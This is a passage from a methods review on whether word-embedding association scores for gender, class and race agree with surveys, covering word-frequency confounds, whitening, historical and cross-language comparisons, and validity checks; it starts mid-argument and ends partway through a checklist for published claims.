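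Another option is to go back to counting neighbours, with an adjustment for frequency. Valentini and colleagues tested a score based on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For a word $x$ and seed lists $A$ and $B$, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

where $P(x\mid A)$ is the probability that a word near one of the seeds in $A$ is $x$. If "nurse" makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female seeds and 10 of every 100,000 near male seeds, the score is $\log 3$, or 1.1. Making the male seeds ten times as common would leave it unchanged, as long as their neighbours stayed the same.

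In shuffled text, this score did not clearly depend on word frequency, although it leaned slightly male for all words. However, it is noisy for rare words and misses associations that appear only through shared neighbours. It also brings back the problem with phrases such as "male nurse".

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, tried to correct BERT's cosines. They divided each cosine by two factors, one for each word, that are smaller for more common words. This raises the similarity of common words, and it roughly halved the amount by which similarity falls as frequency rises. They did not test the method on bias scores, and it would probably change them little. The factor for the word being scored scales all its cosines equally, so it can change the size of the score but not its sign.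 The factors for the seed words could change the balance between the two ends of the scale, but with the published settings each factor changes a cosine by less than a tenth.

Whitening, which spreads words equally in every direction, has a much larger effect. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) applied it to seven sets of vectors and ran ten standard WEATs on each. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of race. In GloVe, the effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24 for the longest list of Black and white names, but only from 1.72 to 1.63 for gender and careers.

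We would expect this if frequency had inflated the race results, but whitening does not use word frequencies and may also remove real associations. Whitening shrinks the directions along which words vary most. If words vary widely in pleasantness, whitening could weaken the race tests because they measure pleasantness. The test of flowers and insects is evidence against this explanation, since it also measures pleasantness but stayed significant in both GloVe and word2vec.

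Evidence is mixed on whether whitening improves agreement with human ratings. In Ono and colleagues' tests, it raised GloVe's correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.48 to 0.59 but slightly lowered the correlation for the Google News vectors, from 0.69 to 0.66. They did not compare the whitened bias scores with human measures of bias. Whitening also lowered agreement with survey ratings when Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tried it on language-model vectors. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without whitening.

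*Zipfian Whitening* (2024) proposes weighting words by their frequency when whitening embeddings. Ordinary whitening first subtracts the average vector, which gives "the" no more weight than a word that hardly ever occurs. The frequency-weighted version still needs testing on association scores.

### How far the warning reaches

The Twitter study compared the same names across 214 small corpora. Most survey checks instead compare different words within one very large corpus, so each name has only one frequency, and even fairly rare names occur often enough to get a usable vector. The Twitter finding therefore doesn't show that the correlations in the 2019 and 2020 surveys are spurious.

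A large corpus does not fully remove the problem, which appeared in the Wikipedia experiments even with more than a billion words. Valentini and colleagues also examined pretrained vectors. In a GloVe set trained on Wikipedia and news, about the 3,000 most common words tended to score as male and rarer words as female. In the Google News vectors, only the 100 most common words shifted strongly towards male, and these are mostly grammatical words that no survey would include. Some of these patterns may reflect real associations, because this text was not shuffled.

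Frequency could matter most for the race scores in the 59-word survey. Four of the words that respondents rated as most African American are first names, such as Shanice and Jamal, which are probably rarer in books and news than Amy or Jake. A score that partly measured rarity could place these names correctly just because they are rare. Joseph and Morgan found that word frequency did not consistently predict how accurately the scores ranked identity words, but frequency could still shift the scores of common and rare words in opposite directions.

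The stronger a correlation is, the harder it is for word frequency to explain all of it. To account for all of a correlation $r$, frequency's correlations with the score and with the survey must multiply to $r$. If the two are equal, each has to be $\sqrt r$. That is only 0.48 for the correlation of 0.23 in the Twitter study, but 0.76 for the Google News class scores, which correlated with ratings at 0.58, and 0.94 for the gender scores, which correlated at 0.88. Ratings of how feminine 59 everyday words are would hardly follow word frequency that closely, so frequency cannot plausibly explain the gender result.

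### A check for frequency

An analyst can test for the problem as follows:

1. Count how often each scored word and each seed word occurs in the corpus, and take logarithms. For ready-made vectors without published counts, use the words' frequency ranks.
2. Correlate log frequency with the scores and with the survey means. If either correlation is close to zero, a straight-line effect of frequency cannot explain the agreement. Otherwise, calculate the partial correlation. For example, if the scores and the survey correlate at 0.5, and frequency correlates at 0.4 with the scores and 0.3 with the survey, the partial correlation is $(0.5-0.12)/\sqrt{0.84\times0.91}$, or 0.43.
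3. If the corpus is available, shuffle it several times, retrain the vectors and score the same words with the same seeds. Agreement between these scores and the survey, beyond what chance would produce, must come from frequency.
4. When comparing regions, write down the expected sign of each correlation in advance. Then report every coefficient with and without a control for the relative frequency of the names, and give its confidence interval.
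5. If the control makes a large difference, sample the text so that each name occurs equally often in every region, and retrain. If the regional differences survive, the control was probably removing a real association.

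## Using the scores to compare decades and countries

Joseph and Morgan point out that historical survey data are often too sparse to trace how beliefs changed. Word-vector scores are therefore most useful for periods and places without surveys, where they are also hardest to check. To check them there, researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as employment statistics, a few old questionnaires or a survey of people alive today.

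### Scores for each decade of the twentieth century

In the 2018 version of their study, Garg and colleagues used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They scored occupations and adjectives by how close they are to words for women and men, or to surnames common among white, Asian and Hispanic Americans. They left out Black Americans, whose most common surnames are largely the same as white Americans'.

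The scores suggest large changes. The gender associations of adjectives shifted more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other two consecutive decades. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

Garg and colleagues checked the method by comparing scores with census figures and people's ratings. They report $r^2$, and the last column of this table gives its square root, the correlation. Where they made several comparisons, "at least" marks the weakest result.

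| Scores | Compared with | $r^2$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of occupations, Google News | share of women, 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Gender of occupations, each decade | share of women in that decade | at least 0.123 | at least 0.35 |
| Hispanic association of occupations, Google News | share of Hispanic workers, 2010 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian association of occupations, Google News | share of Asian workers, 2010 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
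| Gender of occupations, Google News | crowd workers' stereotype ratings | 0.655 | 0.81 |
| Gender of 230 adjectives, 1970s and 1990s | ratings from 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
| Chinese association of character traits | students' stereotypes, 1933, 1951 and 1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |

The scores could match the crowd workers' ratings only because both follow the actual share of women in each occupation. To test this, Garg and colleagues predicted the scores and the ratings from that share and compared the prediction errors. The errors correlated at 0.81, so the scores and ratings reflected common gender associations that employment did not explain.

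Joseph and Morgan cite the study by Garg and colleagues for correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity. In the study, those figures are values of $r^2$, so the correlations are 0.81 and 0.38. They are also based on different kinds of evidence, since the gender figure comes from present-day occupations and a huge collection of news, while the ethnicity figure comes from old stereotypes of Chinese people and much smaller historical corpora. When Garg and colleagues compared their gender measure with old ratings of adjectives, they found two correlations, the weaker of which was only 0.31. The study therefore gives little reason to think that ethnic stereotypes are harder to measure than gender stereotypes when the words and the text are similar.

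### Why agreement in each period does not validate change

Suppose researchers surveyed people in two periods about the class associations of three sports, and trained word vectors on text from each period. The numbers are invented.

| Sport | Survey mean, first period | Survey mean, second period | Score, first period | Score, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 20 | 25 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
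| Baseball | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Golf | 80 | 75 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The scores correlate perfectly with the survey in both periods. But the gap between boxing and golf narrows from 60 points to 50 in the survey, while it widens from 0.6 to 0.8 in the scores. A historian with only the scores would conclude that the class difference between the two sports had grown. The changes in the scores have a correlation of −1 with the changes in the survey.

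This can happen because a correlation ignores the zero point and the units. If $y_{it}$ is the shared belief about word $i$ in period $t$, its score is roughly

$$s_{it}=a_t+b_t\,y_{it}+e_{it}$$

where $a_t$ sets the zero point, $b_t$ sets the units and $e_{it}$ is error. A comparison between periods is safe only if both $a_t$ and $b_t$ stay the same. In the example, one survey point corresponds to 0.01 on the score scale in the first period and 0.016 in the second. The units could change in this way if, for instance, later writers discussed class more explicitly, or if a larger corpus produced less noisy vectors.

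Rescaling the scores to have the same spread in every period does not solve the problem. In the example, it would make the two periods' scores identical and hide the narrowing that the survey found. Claims about how words rank are safer. If golf overtakes tennis on the class dimension, a change in $a_t$ or $b_t$ cannot be the cause, because such a change shifts all the scores together or stretches the whole scale.

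One of Garg and colleagues' own forecasts depends on treating a score of zero as neutral. From the trend between 1960 and 1990, they calculated that adjectives for competence, such as "intelligent", would be equally associated with women and men shortly after 2020. But in every decade's vectors, occupations with equal numbers of women and men lay closer to the words for men.

### Testing change directly

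Garg and colleagues tested whether the scale stayed constant for gender and occupations. A single line fitted to all the decades explained 23.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and letting the line's level differ by decade raised this to 29.8 per cent. Lines fitted to each decade separately were similar to the common one. This is reasonable evidence that a given score meant roughly the same share of women throughout the century, but we can infer little from it about the scale for class or ethnic stereotypes.

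The average gender score of occupations also closely followed the average share of women in them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only nine decades and both averages rose in the later ones, as did many other things. A stricter test would be whether the occupations that women entered fastest were also those whose scores changed most.

Garg and colleagues tested whether changes in the scores matched changes in surveyed stereotypes of Chinese people. In surveys from 1933 and 1969, Princeton students chose the traits they thought applied to Chinese people, such as "industrious" and "superstitious". The change in the percentage of students who chose a trait correlated at 0.69 with the change in the trait's score. The reported p-value of .014 implies about twelve traits, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.90. The result is encouraging, but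 it covers only one ethnic group and students at one elite university.

The scores matched the changes better than the levels, where the correlation was 0.38. With so few traits, the difference could be due to chance. It could also arise because subtracting one year's score from the other's removes any error that is the same in both. For example, if a quirk of the text always puts "quiet" too close to Chinese surnames, that error cancels out of the change.

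Random errors do not cancel, and they are a serious problem over short periods. If the scores in two periods have the same spread and the same reliability, and correlate at $r_{12}$, the reliability of the change is

$$\text{rel}_{\text{change}}=\frac{\text{rel}-r_{12}}{1-r_{12}}$$

Kozlowski and colleagues found that words' class-related scores in one decade usually correlated at more than 0.9 with their scores in the next. If the scores had a reliability of 0.95 and correlated at 0.9, the change between decades would have a reliability of 0.5, so half of the variation in change would be noise. The correlation between the 1900s and the 1990s was 0.6 to 0.7. With a correlation of 0.65 and the same score reliability, the change would have a reliability of 0.86. A historian can therefore trust a difference between the ends of the century much more than a difference between two neighbouring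 decades.

### Class in American books

Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word vectors on books from each decade between 1900 and 1999. They divided class into affluence, status, education, cultivated taste and employment (owner or worker), and added dimensions for morality and gender. They measured the angles between these dimensions to see, for example, how closely affluence was associated with cultivated taste in the books.

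Most of the angles between the dimensions hardly changed over the century. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together, while employment was only weakly related to them. The words that marked a class position changed much more. In the early decades, the strongest words at the owner's end of the employment dimension included "lords", "governor" and "earl", but by the end of the century they included "speculator" and "mogul".

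Education was the main exception to the stable structure. At the start of the twentieth century, words linked to education were only weakly linked to affluence, and only because they were also linked to cultivation. Among words equally linked to cultivation, those with stronger links to education had slightly weaker links to affluence. By the 1990s, education was strongly linked to affluence even after accounting for cultivation.

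Kozlowski and colleagues checked only one of the ten decades against a survey, comparing the 1950s with ratings from 1958, so they had no survey test of their results about change. The angles may be stable partly because of the seed words. If the seeds for both cultivation and morality are mostly compliments, the two dimensions will stay close together even if ideas about class change. The seeds also changed over time, because Kozlowski and colleagues dropped any pair missing from a decade's vectors. "Penurious" appears only in the early decades and "underprivileged" only in the late ones. Recomputing the results with only the pairs that occur in every decade would show whether this matters.

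The finding about education is harder to dismiss, because a general drift in the vectors should have moved the other dimensions too. But a change in the collection's mix of books could still have affected education in particular, for example if the share of academic books grew.

### Who wrote the text

Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to a "literary public", because poor and marginalised people rarely published books. Even for that group, critics have questioned whether the mix of books in the Google collection represents what was published in a given year.

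A change in a corpus's mix of genres can create a trend even when usage within each genre stays the same. Suppose that "nurse" has a gender score of 0.30 in novels and 0.10 in medical books, and that the score for the whole corpus is roughly the weighted average. If the share of novels rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the score rises from 0.14 to 0.22. Readers might conclude that nursing had become more feminine, although its score did not change in either genre. Researchers can check for this by training vectors on each genre separately.

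*Framing the world* (2026), a study of how Chinese media portrayed foreign states, warns that word frequency and vector alignment can also make a word's meaning appear to change when it hasn't. Alignment is a problem when researchers compare a word's vector from 1900 with its vector from 1990, because separately trained sets of vectors don't share the same axes. Association scores avoid this problem because they compare a word with seed words from the same set. Frequency can still affect them, so gender scores could shift if "she" became more common relative to "he" over the decades.

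Using a single newspaper keeps the source more constant but narrows the group of writers. Ma, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China*, used the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Communist Party, from 1950 to 2019. It supplied about 10 million words a year, while the Chinese part of Google Books ranged from about 100,000 to 100 million and had especially little text before 1980. The traits most associated with rich people included "greedy", "treacherous" and "dictatorial", and those associated with poor people included "considerate" and "selfless". Ma and colleagues present these associations as the state's portrayal of the groups. A survey of ordinary Chinese people would not test that claim, since they may not have shared the official view.

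### Japan before and after the war

Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, asked whether gender associations changed when the Allied occupation introduced women's suffrage and legal equality after 1945. They trained word vectors on Japanese books and magazines for every year of the twentieth century, but left 1999 out of the analysis because its vectors were poor. They scored words for home, work and politics by their similarity to 20 pairs of female and male words.

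Words for home stayed on the female side, with no significant trend. Words for work and politics moved towards the male side before 1945 and towards the female side afterwards. By the fitted trends, the average score for politics fell by about 0.012 between 1900 and 1944 and rose by about the same amount between 1946 and 1998. Unless it also jumped around 1945, the score was therefore about the same in 1998 as in 1900.

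Sakai and colleagues had no surveys of attitudes to compare with these trends. They instead compared the scores of 18 occupations with the share of women in each, which the census provides for at most nine years. The correlation across all occupations and years was 0.364. This is poor evidence for their conclusion that the scores mirrored demographic shifts to a meaningful extent, because it combines differences between occupations with changes over time. Geisha are women and most lawyers were men, so the correlation could be positive even if no occupation's score changed with its share of women.

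Within single occupations, none of the correlations was statistically significant. With nine censuses, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the data are too few to show whether the scores followed the workforce.

Sakai and colleagues estimate from authors' names that the share of books written by men also changed, from 92 per cent in 1944 to 66 per cent in 1998. They acknowledge that wartime censorship and the growth of nationalist and military writing could have pushed words for work and politics towards the male side before 1945. The return of women authors could then account for part of the postwar rise. The amount of text also fell sharply in 1945, and again from about 1970 because of copyright, and the vectors were worse in years with less text.

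### Comparing 25 languages

Comparisons between countries raise the same question about scale, since the vectors for each language come from different text. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared gender associations in 25 languages with results from the IAT, the word-sorting test, which measured how strongly people associate men with careers and women with family. About 657,000 people in 39 countries had taken the test online between 2005 and 2016.

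Lewis and Lupyan first checked their method in English. For 4,671 words, gender scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.63 using vectors from film and television subtitles and at 0.59 using vectors from Wikipedia. They then had the career, family and gender words translated, calculated a WEAT effect size for each language, and compared it with the average IAT result in the countries where that language is dominant.

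| Vectors | Languages | Correlation with IAT (95% interval) | Correlation with stated associations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 25 | 0.48 (0.11 to 0.74) | 0.34 (−0.06 to 0.65) |
| Subtitles | 20 | 0.50 (0.08 to 0.77) | −0.08 (−0.50 to 0.38) |

The stated associations are people's answers when asked how strongly they associate careers and family with men and women. These answers did not reliably match the scores, so the study does not support using the scores to compare what people in different countries say they think. But the intervals are so wide that the true correlation with stated associations could be as high as the one with the IAT.

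Lewis and Lupyan suggest that people may learn stereotypes from language, but acknowledge that language may merely reflect stereotypes people already have. A third factor could also affect both, as in the comparison of American regions. One candidate is the age of the population. Countries with older populations had stronger IAT associations, with a correlation of 0.61 across languages even after adjusting for the age of the people tested. But population age correlated at only 0.25 with the Wikipedia scores, so removing its influence would lower the correlation of 0.48 only to about 0.43. National income is another candidate, since richer countries tended to have stronger gender associations in their languages.

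Speakers of languages with more separate occupation words for men and women, like "waiter" and "waitress" in English, also had stronger IAT associations (0.57). Lewis and Lupyan take this as a hint that language shapes stereotypes, because such features of a language change slowly. But the link could also reflect the shared history of related languages and neighbouring countries. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, for example, are not fully independent cases, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

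Everyone took the IAT in English. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this makes a link with people's native languages harder to find. It also means that participants in many countries knew English well, and they may differ from the rest of the population in education and attitudes.

A second test avoided translation by comparing British and American English on 31 topics, such as money and love. British participants tended to have stronger IAT results than Americans on topics where British text had the stronger association, with a correlation of about 0.3. Lewis and Lupyan registered this prediction before the analysis, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons.

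### Recent tests against repeated surveys

The best check on measured change is a survey that asks the same question at different dates. Two studies from 2026 used such surveys, but they tested how well large language models could estimate people's answers in a given country and year, so their results do not directly show how well word vectors would do.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the World Values Survey in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent survey results. They were much worse at tracking change over time. They underestimated its size, showed change in countries where little had occurred, and rarely reproduced reversals.

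Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, collected 10,360 cases from 72 countries in which a survey had asked the same question in the same country in two different years. For each of six models, they kept the three quarters of questions that the model estimated best when given no year, so that gaps in its knowledge of a country would not explain the errors. Where answers had shifted at least moderately, a model's estimates for the two years were both closer to the same year's survey in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. Each estimate was closer to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15 per cent. For example, Canadians' views on abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but the model Llama 3.3 gave similar estimates for both years.

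These results show with real data that a measure can match well at one date but poorly on change. The same design would work for word vectors if survey respondents had rated the same words in two periods and researchers had comparable text from both. The survey would need to be large, because even with three or four rounds of a major survey, Daryani and colleagues could not classify the path of 19 of the 40 countries as stable, steady or reversing once they allowed for sampling error.

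Interviewing older people today is a poor substitute for an old survey. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* (2025) compares vectors from each decade of the twentieth century with the word associations of three age groups, the oldest aged 50 to 90. As its title indicates, people keep updating what words mean to them as the language changes. A 90-year-old's associations with "nurse" therefore partly reflect the present, so they can't show what the word meant to people in the 1950s.

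## What agreement with a survey proves

Suppose a historian finds that "boxing" lies towards the poor end of a class dimension in books from the 1920s, and concludes that Americans of the time saw boxing as a working-class sport. No survey asked them, so the historian has to argue from surveys of other people:

1. For the words in those surveys, the scores agree with people's average ratings.
2. They agree because both reflect a shared belief, not because both reflect something else.
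3. The agreement extends to words, groups and periods that the surveys did not cover.
4. The scores for the 1920s therefore measure what people believed in the 1920s.

The best-supported conclusion is that embedding measures agree with surveys. For gender, studies using different words and vectors mostly found correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. Correlations for class were moderate, and those for race ranged from weak to strong.

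Researchers have done much less to rule out other explanations. Word frequency can't plausibly account for the gender results, and Garg and colleagues found that gender scores matched stereotype ratings even after controlling for the share of women in each job. For class and race, hardly anyone has tested whether the scores partly measure pleasantness, even though many dimensions overlap. In the Twitter study, significant correlations disappeared once the researchers controlled for name frequency. The scores and the human raters can also share the same distortion. Li, Yu and colleagues point out in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) that a program for detecting toxic comments might agree with human raters only because both treat African American English as toxic.

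The survey also has to measure the right thing, which could be an attitude, a known stereotype, a belief about facts or the facts themselves. Suppose the survey means correlate at 0.9 with the belief the historian cares about. If the scores correlate with the survey means at $r$, their correlation with the belief lies somewhere in the range

$$0.9\,r\pm\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-0.9^2)}$$

For the Google News scores, the range is 0.58 to 1.00 for gender, where $r$ was 0.88, and 0.17 to 0.88 for class, where $r$ was 0.58. When the survey is imperfect, moderate agreement therefore leaves a much wider range than strong agreement does.

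Inferring that the agreement also holds for other groups and periods is the weakest step. Researchers can test rival explanations with ratings they already have, but they cannot survey readers from the 1920s. The evidence about the past consists of students' ratings from 1958, two later sets of adjective ratings and about a dozen stereotypes of Chinese people, none of which covers social class.

A score that partly measures something else can pass a survey check in one period and fail in another. Take a class score that is an equal mixture of class and pleasantness, and let the two correlate at $\rho$ across words. The score's correlation with class is then

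$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

With the same seeds and formula, the correlation is 0.87 if people find upper-class things pleasant and $\rho$ is 0.5, but only 0.50 if they resent the rich and $\rho$ is −0.5. Such a reversal is realistic, since the traits most associated with rich people in the *People's Daily* included "greedy" and "treacherous".

### The case for reading shared beliefs from text

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, argue that text by millions of people contains "collective concepts", ideas that a community's language reflects and reinforces. These concepts are more than the sum of what individuals believe, so people can know them without endorsing them. On this view, a huge corpus may be a better guide to a culture than a survey of a few hundred people.

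Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 words for men. In vectors trained on 630 billion words of web text, the words for people were closer to the words for men. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.017, or nearly half a standard deviation.

In surveys, people tend to associate women with traits such as compassion and men with traits such as bravery. Bailey and colleagues found that, in the vectors, words for women were closer to traits stereotypical of women, but words for men were about equally close to traits stereotypical of women and of men. To explain the difference, they suggest that collective concepts may differ from individual beliefs, or that survey questions may exaggerate the contrast by asking people to compare women with men.

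If collective concepts can differ from what people say in surveys, it becomes harder to show that a score is wrong. A researcher could count every agreement with a survey as confirmation and attribute every disagreement to the difference between collective and individual beliefs. To avoid this, the researcher has to say before the comparison which results would count against the scores.

The evidence for a difference is also mixed. For the 145 traits that raters had classified, the gap between the two kinds of trait was 0.016 for words for women and 0.003 for words for men, each with a standard error of 0.007. Both results are within one standard error of 0.0095, so the true gaps could be equal. The difference was clearer for verbs such as "giggle" and "kill", where words for men were, if anything, slightly closer to the verbs typical of women.

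Theories of meaning provide another argument for the method. Structuralist linguists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, not from a link to an object. Similarly, a word vector has meaning only in relation to the others in its set. Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" produces an opposition between two poles, which structuralists considered a basic form of meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues describe word vectors as a relational model of meaning that fits contemporary theories of culture, and *Cultural Cartography with Word Embeddings* (2020) finds them compatible with the prevailing theories of meaning in sociology.

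In *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, Nelson and Einhorn add that a well-chosen corpus can represent the perspective of a particular community. They describe Nelson's 2021 study of narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, in which both Black and white women were more closely associated with domestic life than men were, but Black women were more strongly associated with the economy and white women with culture. No survey could have recovered these associations. Nelson and Einhorn are less confident about large language models, which combine text from so many communities and periods that it is unclear whose perspective they represent.

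### Where the theory of meaning stops fitting

Arseniev-Koehler examines how far four objections to structuralism apply to word vectors. One is that people also learn meanings from their senses and emotions. The nearest neighbours of "apple" include "pear" and "berry" in a standard word2vec model, but include "bite" and "chew" in a version also trained on sounds. A survey respondent who rates apples can draw on having eaten one, whereas a text-only model learns only from what people have written.

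The second objection is that the method places words on a line between two opposites, such as good and evil, so a word that moves towards one must move away from the other. Many concepts don't have this form. Directions on a map, for example, need two oppositions, north–south and east–west. Arseniev-Koehler suggests that language may arrange gender between two poles unusually neatly. If so, the strong survey results for gender are a poor guide to how well the method will work for race, which has no natural opposite.

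Critics also object that structuralism makes meaning look too uniform. Word2vec and GloVe give "depression" one vector, although economists and psychiatrists use the word differently. People's understanding of "awesome" varies with their age, gender and neighbourhood. Survey averages hide the same variation. Giving a word a separate vector for each context solves part of this problem. Arseniev-Koehler cites a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh in which a single vector could explain, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variation among a word's contextual vectors. But contextual vectors can still miss differences between people, because a sentence's wording does not fully reveal who wrote it or who is reading it.

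Structuralism describes language at one moment and has trouble explaining how it changes. Word2vec is somewhat better suited to modeling change because it keeps adjusting its vectors as it processes more text. GloVe doesn't do this, since it compresses one table of counts. In practice, researchers stop the training and compare snapshots from separate periods, each of which needs a lot of text.

These four objections apply mainly to the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, that meaning is use. The weak reading claims only that meaning and use are correlated, which is compatible with all four. But a correlation found for one concept or group may not hold for another.

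### What writers leave unsaid

People rarely write down what everyone already knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that how often people write about something shows how often it happens or how typical it is. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that the phrase "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe". They explain such omissions by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the situation requires and no more.

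A larger corpus does not necessarily fill the gaps. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of image captions, describe where things are relative to each other. Training models on more captions alone did not teach them to reason about position, number, time or negation.

Text can contain indirect evidence of things that writers seldom state, although a simple word-vector model may not recover it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour. Yet *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large language models came much closer than smaller ones to people's judgments of typical colours.

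The rule that writers mention only the unusual is too simple for stereotypes. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, counted how often writers put "male" or "female" before 37 job titles. On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for jobs with a higher share of women (correlation about 0.5). They used "female" more often for these jobs, not just "male", so surprise cannot be the whole explanation. The link was much weaker on Wikipedia.

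Ju and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how uneven a job's gender split was and how often writers mentioned gender. This is only weak evidence against the idea that writers point out exceptions. If writers mentioned gender for every man but no women, it would appear in 5 per cent of references to workers in a job that is 95 per cent female, and 20 per cent in a job that is 80 per cent female. Writers who pointed out every exception could therefore mention gender less often as the split became more uneven.

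Omissions in the text affect a survey check when writers leave out more about some things than others. If writers often discuss the price of handbags but take the price of yachts for granted, a score for expensiveness could rank handbags above yachts while survey respondents do the opposite. Word vectors cannot recover associations that leave no trace in the text.

### The argument of *The Proxy Presumption*

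Li and colleagues use the term "proxy presumption" for the habit of treating a convenient quantity, such as cosine similarity, as a measure of a social concept without enough evidence. They reviewed 17 influential papers, published at computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025, that propose measures of concepts such as hate, ideology and solidarity.

| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
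|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Plausible content | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Treatment of confounders | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Only one paper fully showed convergent validity, and none fully showed discriminant validity, but the standards were strict. A paper got a "yes" for convergent validity only if its measure agreed with a completely independent measure of the same concept, and a "yes" for confounders only if it used formal causal inference methods.

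In their review, Li and colleagues do not report agreement between coders, and they recommend that future reviews use independent coders. The only "yes" for convergent validity went to a measure of how far teachers build on what students say, because it matched "indicators expected to track uptake". Another coder might have called that partial. The 17 papers are not a random sample. Even if they were, and none had full discriminant validity, the true share of papers that have it could still be as high as about 20 per cent.

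The review also doesn't cover the two central survey checks of word-vector scores. By its standards, Kozlowski and colleagues would probably get a "yes" for convergent validity, since they compared their scores with an independent survey of the same words. They would get at most a "partial" for discriminant validity.

#### The gratitude example

Li and colleagues illustrate two of their proposed checks with online comments that people had labelled for emotions. Their gratitude score is the probability, predicted from a vector for the whole comment, that a comment has the label "gratitude". It is not a position between two sets of seed words.

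They first tried to predict the score from features they regarded as irrelevant to gratitude. Length and style explained about 2 per cent of its variance, but topic explained about 78 per cent. They then tested whether the score helped predict the human labels. Predictions from topic, length and style alone ranked a randomly chosen gratitude comment above a randomly chosen other comment 96.6 per cent of the time. Adding the score raised this to 98.3 per cent, which halved the ranking errors.

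The 78 per cent does not show that the score mostly measures the wrong thing, because Li and colleagues derived the topic features from the words in each comment, including "thanks". These supposedly irrelevant features predicted gratitude almost perfectly, so they must contain much of what the score should measure. A better test would use topics, such as sport or cooking, that people had assigned without considering gratitude. Similarly, an analyst who controls for talk of money when measuring a class dimension may remove part of class itself.

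#### Can vectors identify a concept?

Li and colleagues also argue that vectors learned from text alone cannot identify a social concept. Imagine that texts differ in only two ways, class ($c$) and pleasantness ($z$), which are unrelated, normally distributed and equally spread. Now replace them with

$$c'=\frac{c+z}{\sqrt2},\qquad z'=\frac{z-c}{\sqrt2}$$

The new quantities are also unrelated, normally distributed and equally spread. A model built on them can fit the text exactly as well as one built on $c$ and $z$, so we cannot tell from the text whether the model's first axis is class or an equal mixture of class and pleasantness. The replacement rotates the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work too.

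The proof covers programs that receive only text. Seed words add information, and rotating the axes then makes no difference to the score. For any rotation $R$, word $w$ and seed-based direction $d$,

$$\cos(Rw,Rd)=\cos(w,d)$$

because the seed words and the scored word turn together. "Golf" therefore keeps the same association score wherever the axes point.

The two lists of seed words can identify class only if they differ in class and, on average, in nothing else. Real lists rarely meet that condition, so the analyst still needs human ratings to find out what else the score measures.

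A shared topic can also overwhelm the concept being measured. Suppose two scientific papers share a topic vector of length 3, and their unrelated ideas are each represented by a vector of length 1. The papers' cosine similarity is still $9/10$. Subtracting one set of seeds from another avoids much of this problem.

Unrelated content can still shrink a score. On a pure class direction, a word with one unit of class content scores 1 if it has no other content, but $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, if it also has three units of other content. Li and colleagues are right that isolating a concept perfectly doesn't settle which formula to use. For association scores, the choice of formula mainly affects claims about the size of a difference.

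### A checklist for published claims

A reader can judge a claim based on association scores by asking six questions:

1. Does the author state whose beliefs the scores measure, and what kind of belief? The survey question and the seed words should match that target. For *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text Using the Word Embedding Projection* (2026), three specialists in digital health checked candidate seeds against definitions of the concepts.
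2. Is the survey independent of the scores? If the author used the ratings to choose seeds, vectors or settings, the reported agreement is probably too high.
3. Did the author test words that played no part in building the dimension? Bailey and colleagues repeated their analyses with one word removed each time. This shows that no single word produced the result, but it is no substitute for a new list.
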